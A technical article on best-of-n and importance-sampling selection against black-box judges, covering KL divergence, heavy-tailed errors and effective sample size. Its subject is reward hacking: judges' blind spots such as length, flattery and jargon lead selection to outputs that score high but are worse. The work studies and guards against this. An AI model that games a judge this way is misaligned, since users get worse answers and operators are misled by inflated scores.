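# Best-of-n and Importance-Sampling Selection Against Black-Box Judges, and Reward Hacking

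## How outputs are selected by score, and what a black-box judge is

Best-of-n sampling improves a generative model's outputs without further training. The model produces n candidates for the same request, a scoring system rates each one, and the user receives only the highest-rated candidate. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the simplest of a family of methods that steer a trained model during use, for instance towards more stable proteins or more attractive images. The method requires extra computation because the model has to generate n outputs to deliver one.

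The other drawback is that selection depends on the scores, which are never perfect. Generating more candidates produces more good outputs, but also more that score well for bad reasons. Beyond some number of candidates, these can be selected so often that quality falls while scores keep rising, which researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the health benefits of regular exercise. The chatbot writes 16 answers, a second model grades each from 0 to 10, and the user sees the one with the highest grade. The chatbot is the *generator*, and its probabilities of writing each possible answer form the *base distribution*. The grading model is the *judge*. The user wants an accurate and useful answer. An answer's *true quality* is how well it meets that goal, and nothing in the procedure measures it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls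 true quality an idealisation, so experiments have to use a substitute, such as expert review, independently written tests or a stronger model. For example, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used one reward model (a neural network that predicts how much people would like an answer) as the measure of true quality, and trained small models on its labels to serve as fallible judges.

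### Two selection rules

Best-of-n, for a chosen number n, goes as follows.

1. Draw n answers independently from the generator.
2. Get the judge's score for each.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a gentler version, which leaves the last choice partly to chance.

1. Draw n answers independently from the generator.
2. Get the judge's score for each; call them $s_1, \dots, s_n$.
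3. Give answer $i$ the probability $e^{s_i/T} / \sum_j e^{s_j/T}$.
4. Draw one answer with these probabilities and return it.

The number $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the chatbot wrote only four answers and the judge gave them 8, 7, 5 and 2. The chance of returning each one then depends on the temperature like this:

| Temperature | Answer A (score 8) | Answer B (score 7) | Answer C (score 5) | Answer D (score 2) |
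|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.6% | 25.4% | 24.9% | 24.1% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 53.2% | 32.3% | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At a temperature of 100 the choice is nearly uniform, and choosing uniformly among independent draws is equivalent to taking one answer from the chatbot without using the judge. At 0.1 the rule almost always picks the highest-scoring answer, as best-of-n does. Suppose answer A scored 8 because of padding and B is the better answer. Best-of-n returns A every time. Soft best-of-n at a temperature of 2 returns B about a third of the time, but it also returns C or D about one time in seven. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, describe the same trade-off in robot controllers, where a very low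 temperature favours actions with overestimated scores and a very high one makes little use of the scores.

Selection here depends only on score differences relative to the temperature. A judge that scores from 0 to 1 needs one tenth the temperature of one that scores from 0 to 10, which is why the robotics study first divides its scores by a measure of how much they vary among candidates. The original soft best-of-n paper uses λ for the temperature, while Khalaf and colleagues use it for the inverse, so raising λ weakens the preference for high scores in the original paper and strengthens it in theirs.

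### The tilted distribution

Selection changes which outputs come out, and the usual measure of how much is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a selected distribution $Q$ and a base distribution $P$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is the average, over outputs drawn from $Q$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier $Q$ makes each output than $P$ does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes large when selection puts a lot of probability on outputs that the generator rarely writes.

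Someone who wants high scores without straying far from the generator can look for the distribution $Q$ that maximises the expected score minus a KL penalty,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[r(x)]-T\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where $r(x)$ is the judge's score. The problem has an exact solution, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in their survey:

$$P_T(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{r(x)/T}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x P(x)\,e^{r(x)/T}.$$

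This is the *tilted distribution*. It maximizes the objective, which can be written as $T\log Z - T\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_T)$. The first term does not depend on $Q$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $Q = P_T$.

The soft best-of-n paper illustrates its theory with three possible outputs that have base probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Tilting at a temperature of 0.25 changes the probabilities to about 0.32, 0.15 and 0.53. The rare third output becomes the most common one, the expected score rises from 0.09 to 0.46, and the KL divergence is about 0.93 (in natural logarithms). This is a large improvement without any training if the third output deserves its score, but if the judge scored it too high by mistake, more than half of all users now get an overrated output.

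The same penalised objective underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for fine-tuning chatbots on people's preferences, so fine-tuning and selection are more closely related than they appear. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) puts ordinary best-of-n in the same broad class because it also reweights the base distribution towards high scores, though with different weights.

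Sampling directly from a language model's tilted distribution is infeasible because the constant $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, and the number of answers grows exponentially with their length. Soft best-of-n approximates the tilted distribution using only samples and scores. For a fixed temperature, its KL distance from that distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Low temperatures can need many samples, however. As the temperature approaches zero, the tilted distribution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, and a search needs more than $1/P(x)$ draws to be likely to find an output of probability $P(x)$. Other samplers draw from a different distribution and correct the mismatch with importance weights.

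### Judges without gradients

The gradient of a score gives the small change to an output that would raise the score fastest. A search can follow the gradient when one is available. For example, diffusion image generators, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps, can use the judge's gradient at every step to raise the score. A *black-box judge* returns scores but no gradient that the search can use. The gradient may be missing for several reasons.

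Gradients can't flow directly through text, because text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) with no tiny steps between them. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) gets around this by replacing each chosen token with a weighted blend of all tokens. The method also has to translate between the vocabularies of the generator and the judge, because the two models split text into different pieces.

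Another is the lack of access to a judge's internals. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as graders, and each comparison produced only a verdict on which of two answers was better. The companies that run such models do not release their internals.

In science and engineering, the judge is often a simulation or other program rather than a neural network. Uehara and colleagues list simulations of how a drug molecule docks into a protein, and models built on decision trees. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. *Evolvable Conditional Diffusion* (2025) gives two commercial programs as examples, Abaqus, which computes the stresses in a structure, and Ansys Fluent, which computes the flow of a fluid. Both can score a design but can't differentiate the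 score. Test suites for programming tasks are also judges of this sort, since they report only which tests a program passes.

A reward model, by contrast, is a neural network and has gradients, and Uehara and colleagues note that many useful judges of images and text are differentiable. Best-of-n uses only the final score, so whether a judge counts as a black box depends partly on the search method. The results on best-of-n apply to a differentiable reward model just as they do to a docking program.

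A judge that provides no gradients is harder to attack in some ways. With gradients, a search can construct an output that the generator would practically never write, whereas best-of-n can only return something the generator did write. But selection needs only scores, and, as Wahi points out, a search can exploit the judge's defect without containing any representation of it, simply by keeping the outputs that score highest. If one answer in a hundred gets an undeserved top score because of a flaw in the judge, 16 draws include such an answer about 15% of the time, 100 draws about 63%, and 500 draws more than 99%. A search can also find a direction of improvement using only scores from the judge. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) does so by sampling outputs and weighting the generator's own gradient by the score of each.

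### Overestimation, reward hacking and blind spots

An undeserved top score can involve two problems that are easily confused. *Overestimation* means that the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality. *Reward hacking* means that searching for a higher score has begun to make the true quality worse. Suppose score and true quality are measured on the same ten-point scale, and a single answer from the chatbot averages 6 on each. With 16 draws, the selected answer averages a score of 8 and a true quality of 7. The judge has overestimated it, but the user is still better off than with a single draw. With 1,000 draws, the score rises to 9 but the true quality falls to 5, which is worse than a single draw.

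Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking precisely for selection methods with one setting for strength, such as n, where a higher setting raises both the expected score and the KL divergence from the generator. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some setting, expected true quality is lower than it was at that setting, even though the score continues to rise. They call that setting the hacking threshold. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where best-of-n accuracy first rises and then falls as the number of draws increases.

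Overestimation does not imply hacking. In Wahi's example, a judge adds the same constant to every score, so it overestimates every answer but still ranks them perfectly. Drawing more answers therefore cannot lower expected true quality. Hacking can also occur without overestimation, because subtracting a large enough constant from a hackable judge's scores puts them below true quality but leaves the selection errors unchanged. So a gap between score and quality is weak evidence of hacking by itself. Hacking depends on whether the judge's errors favour the answers that get selected.

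The definition also leaves out some cases. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary that the judge rewarded, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. This is not reward hacking in the strict sense because performance did not get worse, but the pass rate would have badly misled an operator who trusted it.

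The errors that selection can exploit are often mundane. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features linked to such errors: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 questions and had a language model rewrite answers to increase that feature while keeping the rest much the same. For a question about exercise, one rewrite made a plain sentence on heart health, muscles and stress far longer but added little information. The jargon version used the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people then judged each pair of answers, and their majority vote was used as the human verdict.

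Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Reward models disagreed with the majority more than 50% of the time on vagueness and jargon. Language models acting as graders chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models also strongly favoured lists, but people liked them too, and disagreement was only about 15%. A strong preference for a feature is a blind spot only where the feature does not also improve true quality. The rewrites deliberately exaggerated each feature, so these rates do not measure how often 16 ordinary chatbot answers would differ enough to mislead the judge.

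Some of this seems to come from the people whose choices train the judges. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators picked that answer 65.5% of the time. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may choose based on length, tone or formatting.

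It is less settled whether judges overrate answers that sound confident. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language-model graders and found that confident wording shifted their verdicts, but in its instruction-following test they favoured neutral wording over emphatic certainty. The direction of the effect therefore needs to be checked for each judge.

An image judge may overrate a particular style. Uehara and colleagues use the LAION Aesthetic Predictor, a model that rates how attractive a picture looks, as a typical image judge. If it overrates soft light and saturated colour, a search for a picture of a red bicycle could select a glowing sunset with half the bicycle missing.

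*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists other biases of language-model graders, including sensitivity to the order of the answers and a preference for their own text. It argues that how biased a judge is and what happens when an optimiser is attached to it are separate questions. A grader that overrates long answers may do little harm when it marks a single essay, but the same bias can decide the outcome when it picks one answer from a thousand. So it matters when a stronger search starts exploiting the judge, whether the scores and samples give any warning of this, and what reduces the damage when nobody can repair the judge.

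## Why the highest-scoring output is overrated

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so converting them from a ten-point scale to a hundred-point one wouldn't change which output wins. The mathematics is simpler if we replace each output's score with its percentile $u$, the share of the generator's outputs that score no higher. If no two outputs tie, the percentile of a single random draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for any judge and task.

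The winner of n draws has a percentile below $u$ only if all n draws do. The draws are independent, so the probability of that is $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

$$p_n(u)=n\,u^{n-1}.$$

For n = 1 the density is flat. For n = 10, an output at the very top of the ranking is ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be without selection, and an output at the median is about a fiftieth as likely. Selection never makes an output more than n times as likely. The selected output's average percentile is $n/(n+1)$, or about 0.99 for 100 draws.

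The KL divergence from the base distribution follows directly:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ among winners. The formula gives about 1.40 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for 10 draws, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. At large $n$, each tenfold increase in sampling adds about 2.3 nats.

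Many papers used this formula as if it were exact for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. It is exact when scores vary continuously and no single output has a probability above zero. But a language model has a finite set of possible answers, and an answer with a probability of one half fills half of the percentile range, so a draw at a higher percentile within that half gives the same answer. In the paper's example, a generator produces one of two outputs with equal probability and the judge prefers one of them. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. A test suite that reports only pass or fail has the same effect when half of all programs pass, because extra draws don't matter once one program has passed.

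The error is small when repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With 1,000 draws and a $\delta$ of one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.002 nats. Long chatbot answers often meet this condition, but one-word answers don't.

The divergence does not depend on whether the judge is any good. A judge that ranks outputs perfectly and one that ranks them exactly backwards give the same KL divergence at the same n. What separates them is $q(u)$, the average true quality of outputs at percentile $u$, which determines the expected true quality of the winner:

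$$f(n)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

### A judge with random errors

Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the judge's score is that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The judge is unbiased because its errors average zero across everything the generator writes.

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages about $\sqrt2 \times 2.51 \approx 3.55$. Quality and error enter the score in the same way, so each accounts for half of this on average. The winner's true quality therefore averages about 1.77, and the judge overestimates it by the same amount.

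The judge's scoring errors are harmless on average until someone selects on the score. An output can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrated it, and for most top-scoring outputs both are partly true. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

But this is overestimation, not reward hacking, because the winner's true quality keeps rising with n, averaging 1.09 with 10 draws, 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000. A noisier judge slows the improvement without reversing it. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, quality would account for only a fifth of the winning score, but the winner of 100 draws would still average about 1.12 in quality, which is better than a random draw.

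### A judge with one blind spot

Now suppose a judge scores every output correctly except one in 1,000. Those exceptions have a feature that earns the top score, although their true quality is −3, worse than almost all of the generator's other outputs. The other outputs have standard normal quality, as before.

If none of the n draws has the flaw, which happens with probability $0.999^n$, the best output wins. Otherwise a flawed one does. With $m_n$ for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 for 10, 100 and 1,000 draws), expected quality is

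$$f(n)=0.999^n\,m_n-3\left(1-0.999^n\right).$$

The table compares the two judges. The KL column applies to both, provided that the flawed outputs do not tie exactly with one another.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Random errors: winning score | Random errors: true quality | Blind spot: chance that a flawed output wins | Blind spot: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | about 0 |
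| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | −0.71 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | −3.00 |

With the blind spot, true quality peaks at about 2.01 near 70 draws. By a little over 700 draws, the selected answer is no better than a single random one. A rarer flaw delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

With up to roughly 150 draws, the judge with the blind spot picks better outputs than the noisy judge. It is also far more accurate on ordinary outputs, and an auditor who checked it on 100 random outputs would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

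### Light and heavy error tails

Random errors did no lasting damage in the first example because they were normally distributed, which made large errors extremely rare. Errors from other distributions can do lasting damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this happens for scores that are the sum of true quality and an independent error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

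The important property of each distribution is its tail, meaning how quickly the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks as $x$ grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Incomes are a standard example. The normal distribution is light-tailed because this probability shrinks faster than any exponential.

Kwa and colleagues look at all outputs that score above a threshold, and raise the threshold towards infinity. They prove two results:

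- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential (and falls smoothly enough), and quality has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average quality above the threshold grows without bound.
- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the average quality above the threshold returns to the average of the base distribution. All the selection pressure ends up selecting for error.

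An earlier blog post from the same project, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explains the difference by considering the most likely way to reach a high score. If quality and error are both standard normal, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times likelier to be split 3 and 3 than 6 and 0, because each equal step further into a normal tail reduces the density by a larger factor. If both instead have a heavy-tailed density proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, the 6 and 0 split is almost 3 times likelier than the even one, and for a score of 100 the factor is over 60. A very high score then comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, and if the error has the heavier tail, it nearly always comes from error.

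These theorems apply to thresholds rather than to best-of-n, but the two are close because the winner of n draws usually comes from about the top $1/n$ of outputs. In the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a later post in the same series, its author expects the threshold result to hold for best-of-n too.

A simulation by Kwa and colleagues supports this. They ran best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, and in almost every case quality varied twice as much as the error. With normal errors, true quality kept rising as the number of draws grew. They then tried three heavy-tailed error distributions, each with two distributions of quality. In five of these six combinations, quality rose at first and began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 draws. In the sixth, it peaked only near the maximum number of draws. In a seventh type of case, the errors were so heavy-tailed that their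 variance was infinite, and selection never clearly improved quality. They ran each setting only 100 times, so the locations of the peaks are approximate, but the contrast with normal errors is clear.

The word "catastrophic" overstates the result. As a commenter on the first post objected, ending up back at the base average is not very bad. When the judge's errors are independent of quality, best-of-n cannot do worse than that on average, because for any given error a better output scores higher. The blind spot took quality far below the base average because the judge's errors depended on quality, with the largest overestimates going to terrible outputs.

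Independence is also the weakest assumption in the theory. The later post calls it "pretty unrealistic", but it is difficult to replace with a milder one. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the judge scores every output with quality above 1 or below −1 exactly right. On the middling outputs in between, it makes unbiased normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. If it made errors of that size on all outputs, the quality of the selected outputs would grow without bound as the threshold rose. But because the judge is accurate about the best outputs, it never overrates them, and at high thresholds they are far outnumbered by middling outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0, but it is 1, because the middling outputs with quality closest to 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. Either way, making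 the judge more accurate on the best outputs has made strong selection much worse.

It is unclear whether real judges' errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 short texts from the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also used an optimiser to construct high-scoring strings of tokens, but the gains were small. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though 16,000 samples provide little evidence about rarer outputs. In earlier experiments, optimising against small reward models nevertheless lowered true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are dependent. Heavy tails are more plausible for simulators. According to the later post, learning agents often exploit physics simulations to produce values thousands of times larger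 than normal.

That post also suggests squeezing the score into a bounded range, such as 0 to 1, to prevent the problem in training. This does nothing for best-of-n, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same output on top.

### What a small KL divergence allows

Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty, a common safeguard in fine-tuning that is supposed to keep a model close to outputs that the judge can assess. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

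For example, suppose the chance that an output's score exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average score by about 15. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.15, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003. Almost everything either policy writes looks normal. If the high scores come from the judge's errors, the extra 15 points don't benefit the user.

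Best-of-n makes no output more than n times likelier, so it would need an n of at least ten million to match the first of these policies, which makes some outputs ten million times likelier. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of that ratio over the base distribution and subtracts 1, is large for both policies. It is about 100,000 for the first and 100 million for the second, even though the second has the smaller KL divergence. In the discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a co-author cites a 2025 proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that limiting the chi-squared divergence bounds the gap between score and quality, provided the two have a minimum correlation.

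### How often quality can turn

The tail results describe the limit of very strong selection, while Khalaf and colleagues study what happens before that limit. Their main theorem states that, under three conditions, expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger.

1. Stronger selection must consistently favour higher scores. For any two outputs, raising the strength must raise the odds of getting the higher-scoring one. Going from $n_1$ to $n_2$ draws multiplies the density at percentile $u$ by $(n_2/n_1)\,u^{n_2-n_1}$, which increases with $u$, so best-of-n qualifies.
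2. The derivative of the log density with respect to the strength must be continuous and increase with the percentile. For best-of-n it is $1/n+\log u$, which does.
3. True quality must have a lower and an upper limit.

This leaves four possible shapes. The table shows one judge for each, on a task where every answer is either right or wrong. The judges differ only in where they rank the right answers, and the last three columns give the chance that the highest-scoring answer is right.

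| Shape | Where the right answers rank | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Top half | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Reward hacking | 50th to 99th percentile | 49% | 90% | 37% |
| Decline, then improvement | Bottom half and top 1% | 51% | 10% | 63% |
| Immediate decline | Bottom half | 50% | 0.1% | nearly 0% |

Khalaf and colleagues call the third shape "reward grokking". It could arise if a judge scores polished but wrong arguments above clumsy correct ones, and gives its very highest scores only to answers that are both polished and correct. Someone who stopped after 10 draws would miss the recovery.

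The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, which limits the shape of the curve but still allows steady improvement. Whether a particular judge gets hacked depends on how good its highest-ranked outputs are, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

The theorem is also false as stated. One counterexample is a judge that ranks the right answers between the 50th and 80th percentiles and in the top 1%. The highest-scoring output is right 31% of the time with 1 draw, 42% with 3, 18% with 15 and 63% with 100. Quality rises, falls and rises again, although this judge meets every condition of the theorem. The proof relies on a theorem by Samuel Karlin, which limits how often an average can change sign when the function being averaged stays fixed. In the proof, that function changes with the strength of selection, so Karlin's theorem doesn't apply.

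A narrower claim does hold for best-of-n. If quality changes direction at most once from the bottom of the ranking to the top, then expected quality changes direction at most once as n grows. This follows from Karlin's theorem, which implies that expected quality cannot cross any given level more often as n grows than $q(u)$ crosses it from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The blind spot meets this condition, because quality rises with the score through 99.9% of the ranking and then drops. For judges with several separate flaws, the first peak in expected quality may not be the highest.

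Khalaf and colleagues also offer a test for telling the four shapes apart. For example, if $q(u)$ rises at the very bottom of the ranking and falls at the very top, the test predicts reward hacking, with expected quality rising and then falling as the number of draws grows. But the peak can be below one draw, the fewest anyone can take. With $q(u)=0.2+0.8u-u^2$, the test predicts this pattern, but the calculated peak is at about 0.7 draws, so expected quality drops from 0.27 with one draw to 0.23 with two and 0.20 with three.

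The derivative of expected quality gives a more direct criterion, and it needs no assumption about the number of turns. Treating n as continuous,

$$f'(n)=\int_0^1 q(u)\left(\frac1n+\log u\right)n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The rate at which expected quality changes with n equals the covariance between quality and $\log u$ among the outputs that win at the current n, because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ among winners. Here u is the fraction of outputs that the judge ranks below a given output. Increasing n slightly helps if the higher-ranked winners tend to be better, and hurts if they tend to be worse. With 1,000 draws, nearly all winners come from the top 1% of the ranking and most come from the top 0.1%. A test of the judge on 1,000 random outputs would include, on average, one output from that top 0.1%.

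## Importance weights, effective sample size and moving proposals

Best-of-n keeps only one output, whereas importance sampling keeps the whole pool and weights each output so that the pool can represent a different distribution from the one it was drawn from. The weights also give an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted outputs the pool is equivalent to. Calculating it takes very little compute and requires no knowledge of true quality, so it would be a convenient warning sign for reward hacking, but whether it can serve as one depends on the inputs used to calculate it.

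### Weights for the tilted distribution

Let $h(x)$ be any property of an output, such as its length or its true quality, and write $\beta=1/T$ for the inverse temperature. The average of $h$ under the tilted distribution is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[h]=\sum_x \frac{P(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z}\,h(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\beta r(x)}h(x)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\beta r(x)}\right]}.$$

Both averages on the right are over the base distribution, so a pool of N ordinary outputs can estimate them. With the weight $w_i=e^{\beta r(x_i)}$ for output $i$, the estimate is

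$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,h(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling, because dividing by the sum of the weights removes the unknown constant $Z$. The division also introduces a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Soft best-of-n draws one output from the weighted pool, using the normalised weights $w_i/\sum_j w_j$ as the probabilities.

The outputs may also come from some other distribution $q$, the proposal. The weight then needs a second factor:

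$$w_i=\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,e^{\beta r(x_i)}.$$

The ratio $P/q$ cancels the proposal's own preferences. If $q$ produces an output ten times as often as the base does, each copy counts a tenth as much. Computing the ratio requires probabilities from both distributions, which a text generator behind a commercial interface may not provide. The ratio can be hard to compute even with full access. *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (Ou, Pani and Li, 2025) uses a special treatment for one common way of running text diffusion models, because the ratio has no explicit form there.

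### Effective sample size

The effective sample size of a weighted pool is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are the same, and approaches 1 when one output has nearly all the weight. For four outputs drawn from the base with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, it depends on the inverse temperature as follows.

| Inverse temperature | Weight of score 0 | Weight of score 1 | Weight of score 2 | Weight of score 3 | Effective sample size |
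|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2% | 8.7% | 23.7% | 64.4% | 2.09 |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95.0% | 1.10 |

At an inverse temperature of 3, the top scorer has almost all the weight, so the pool's effective sample size is close to one. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, also test a simpler version of effective sample size, one divided by the largest normalised weight. For these four outputs it gives 1.55 and 1.05.

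The effective sample size was originally defined as the number of direct draws from the target that would estimate an average with the same variance as the weighted pool. The formula above approximates this number. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, believe that thousands of publications use the formula, but they could find no published derivation of the last step in deriving it. They worked out that step themselves and found that it needs several assumptions that rarely hold. In their tests on estimating the mean of a normal target, the formula overstated the true effective sample size whenever the proposal was centred in the wrong place, and the overstatement grew with the mismatch. When the proposal had the wrong width, the formula sometimes understated it.

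What the formula does measure is the spread of the weights, and this has an exact meaning for large pools. Dividing by N gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N}=\frac{\left(\frac1N\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\frac1N\sum_i w_i^2}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_q[w]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}.$$

The weights are proportional to the ratio of the target $Q$ to the proposal $q$, and that ratio averages 1 over the proposal. The limit is therefore one divided by the average squared ratio, and the average squared ratio is the chi-squared divergence plus 1:

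$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{1+\chi^2(Q\,\|\,q)}.$$

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives the same argument line by line. *Recursive Adaptive Importance Sampling with Optimal Replenishment* (2025) uses the identity in reverse to judge a proposal by its weights, since the proposal whose weights vary least has the smallest chi-squared divergence from the target.

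The same identity covers ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-n multiplies the density of an output at percentile $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, so giving each output in a base pool that weight makes the pool imitate best-of-n. The average squared weight is

$$\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du=\frac{n^2}{2n-1},$$

and the effective fraction of the pool is $(2n-1)/n^2$, or roughly $2/n$. A pool of 1,000 outputs is worth 190 when it imitates best-of-10, about 20 when it imitates best-of-100, and only 2 when it imitates best-of-1,000.

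With this reweighting, someone with true-quality labels for 1,000 outputs can estimate how good best-of-n would be for many values of n without drawing more outputs. The estimate for best-of-100 will be about as noisy as an average over 20 labels.

### How large a pool must be

The chi-squared divergence gives one estimate of how many samples a target requires. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) quotes a bound on the error of the weighted average that is informative only when the pool is larger than $1+\chi^2$. A pool that large is safe but can be much larger than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that a pool of roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|q)}$ is often both necessary and sufficient. With far fewer samples, an estimate whose weights are not self-normalised is probably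 wrong even for a property that every output has, whose true average is 1. They also proved a similar threshold for self-normalised weights.

For best-of-100 from a base pool, the two answers nearly agree: $1+\chi^2$ is about 50 and the exponential of the KL divergence is about 37. They are close because best-of-n makes no output more than n times likelier. In other cases they can be far apart. For example, if a generator tosses a fair coin 100 times and the judge's score is the number of heads, tilting at an inverse temperature of 0.85 is the same as using a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is then 8.2 nats, which implies about 3,700 samples, while $1+\chi^2$ is 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that squaring the weights lets a few enormous ones dominate, while taking logarithms dampens them. The exponential of the KL divergence never exceeds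 $1+\chi^2$, but $1+\chi^2$ can be larger by any factor.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule gives only a rough sample size. The theorem allows for the typical variation in the logarithm of the weight among outputs from the target, which is about 3.9 nats in the coin example. Adding this to the divergence or subtracting it gives a range of about 80 to 180,000 samples. The rule is precise only when the variation is small compared with the divergence.

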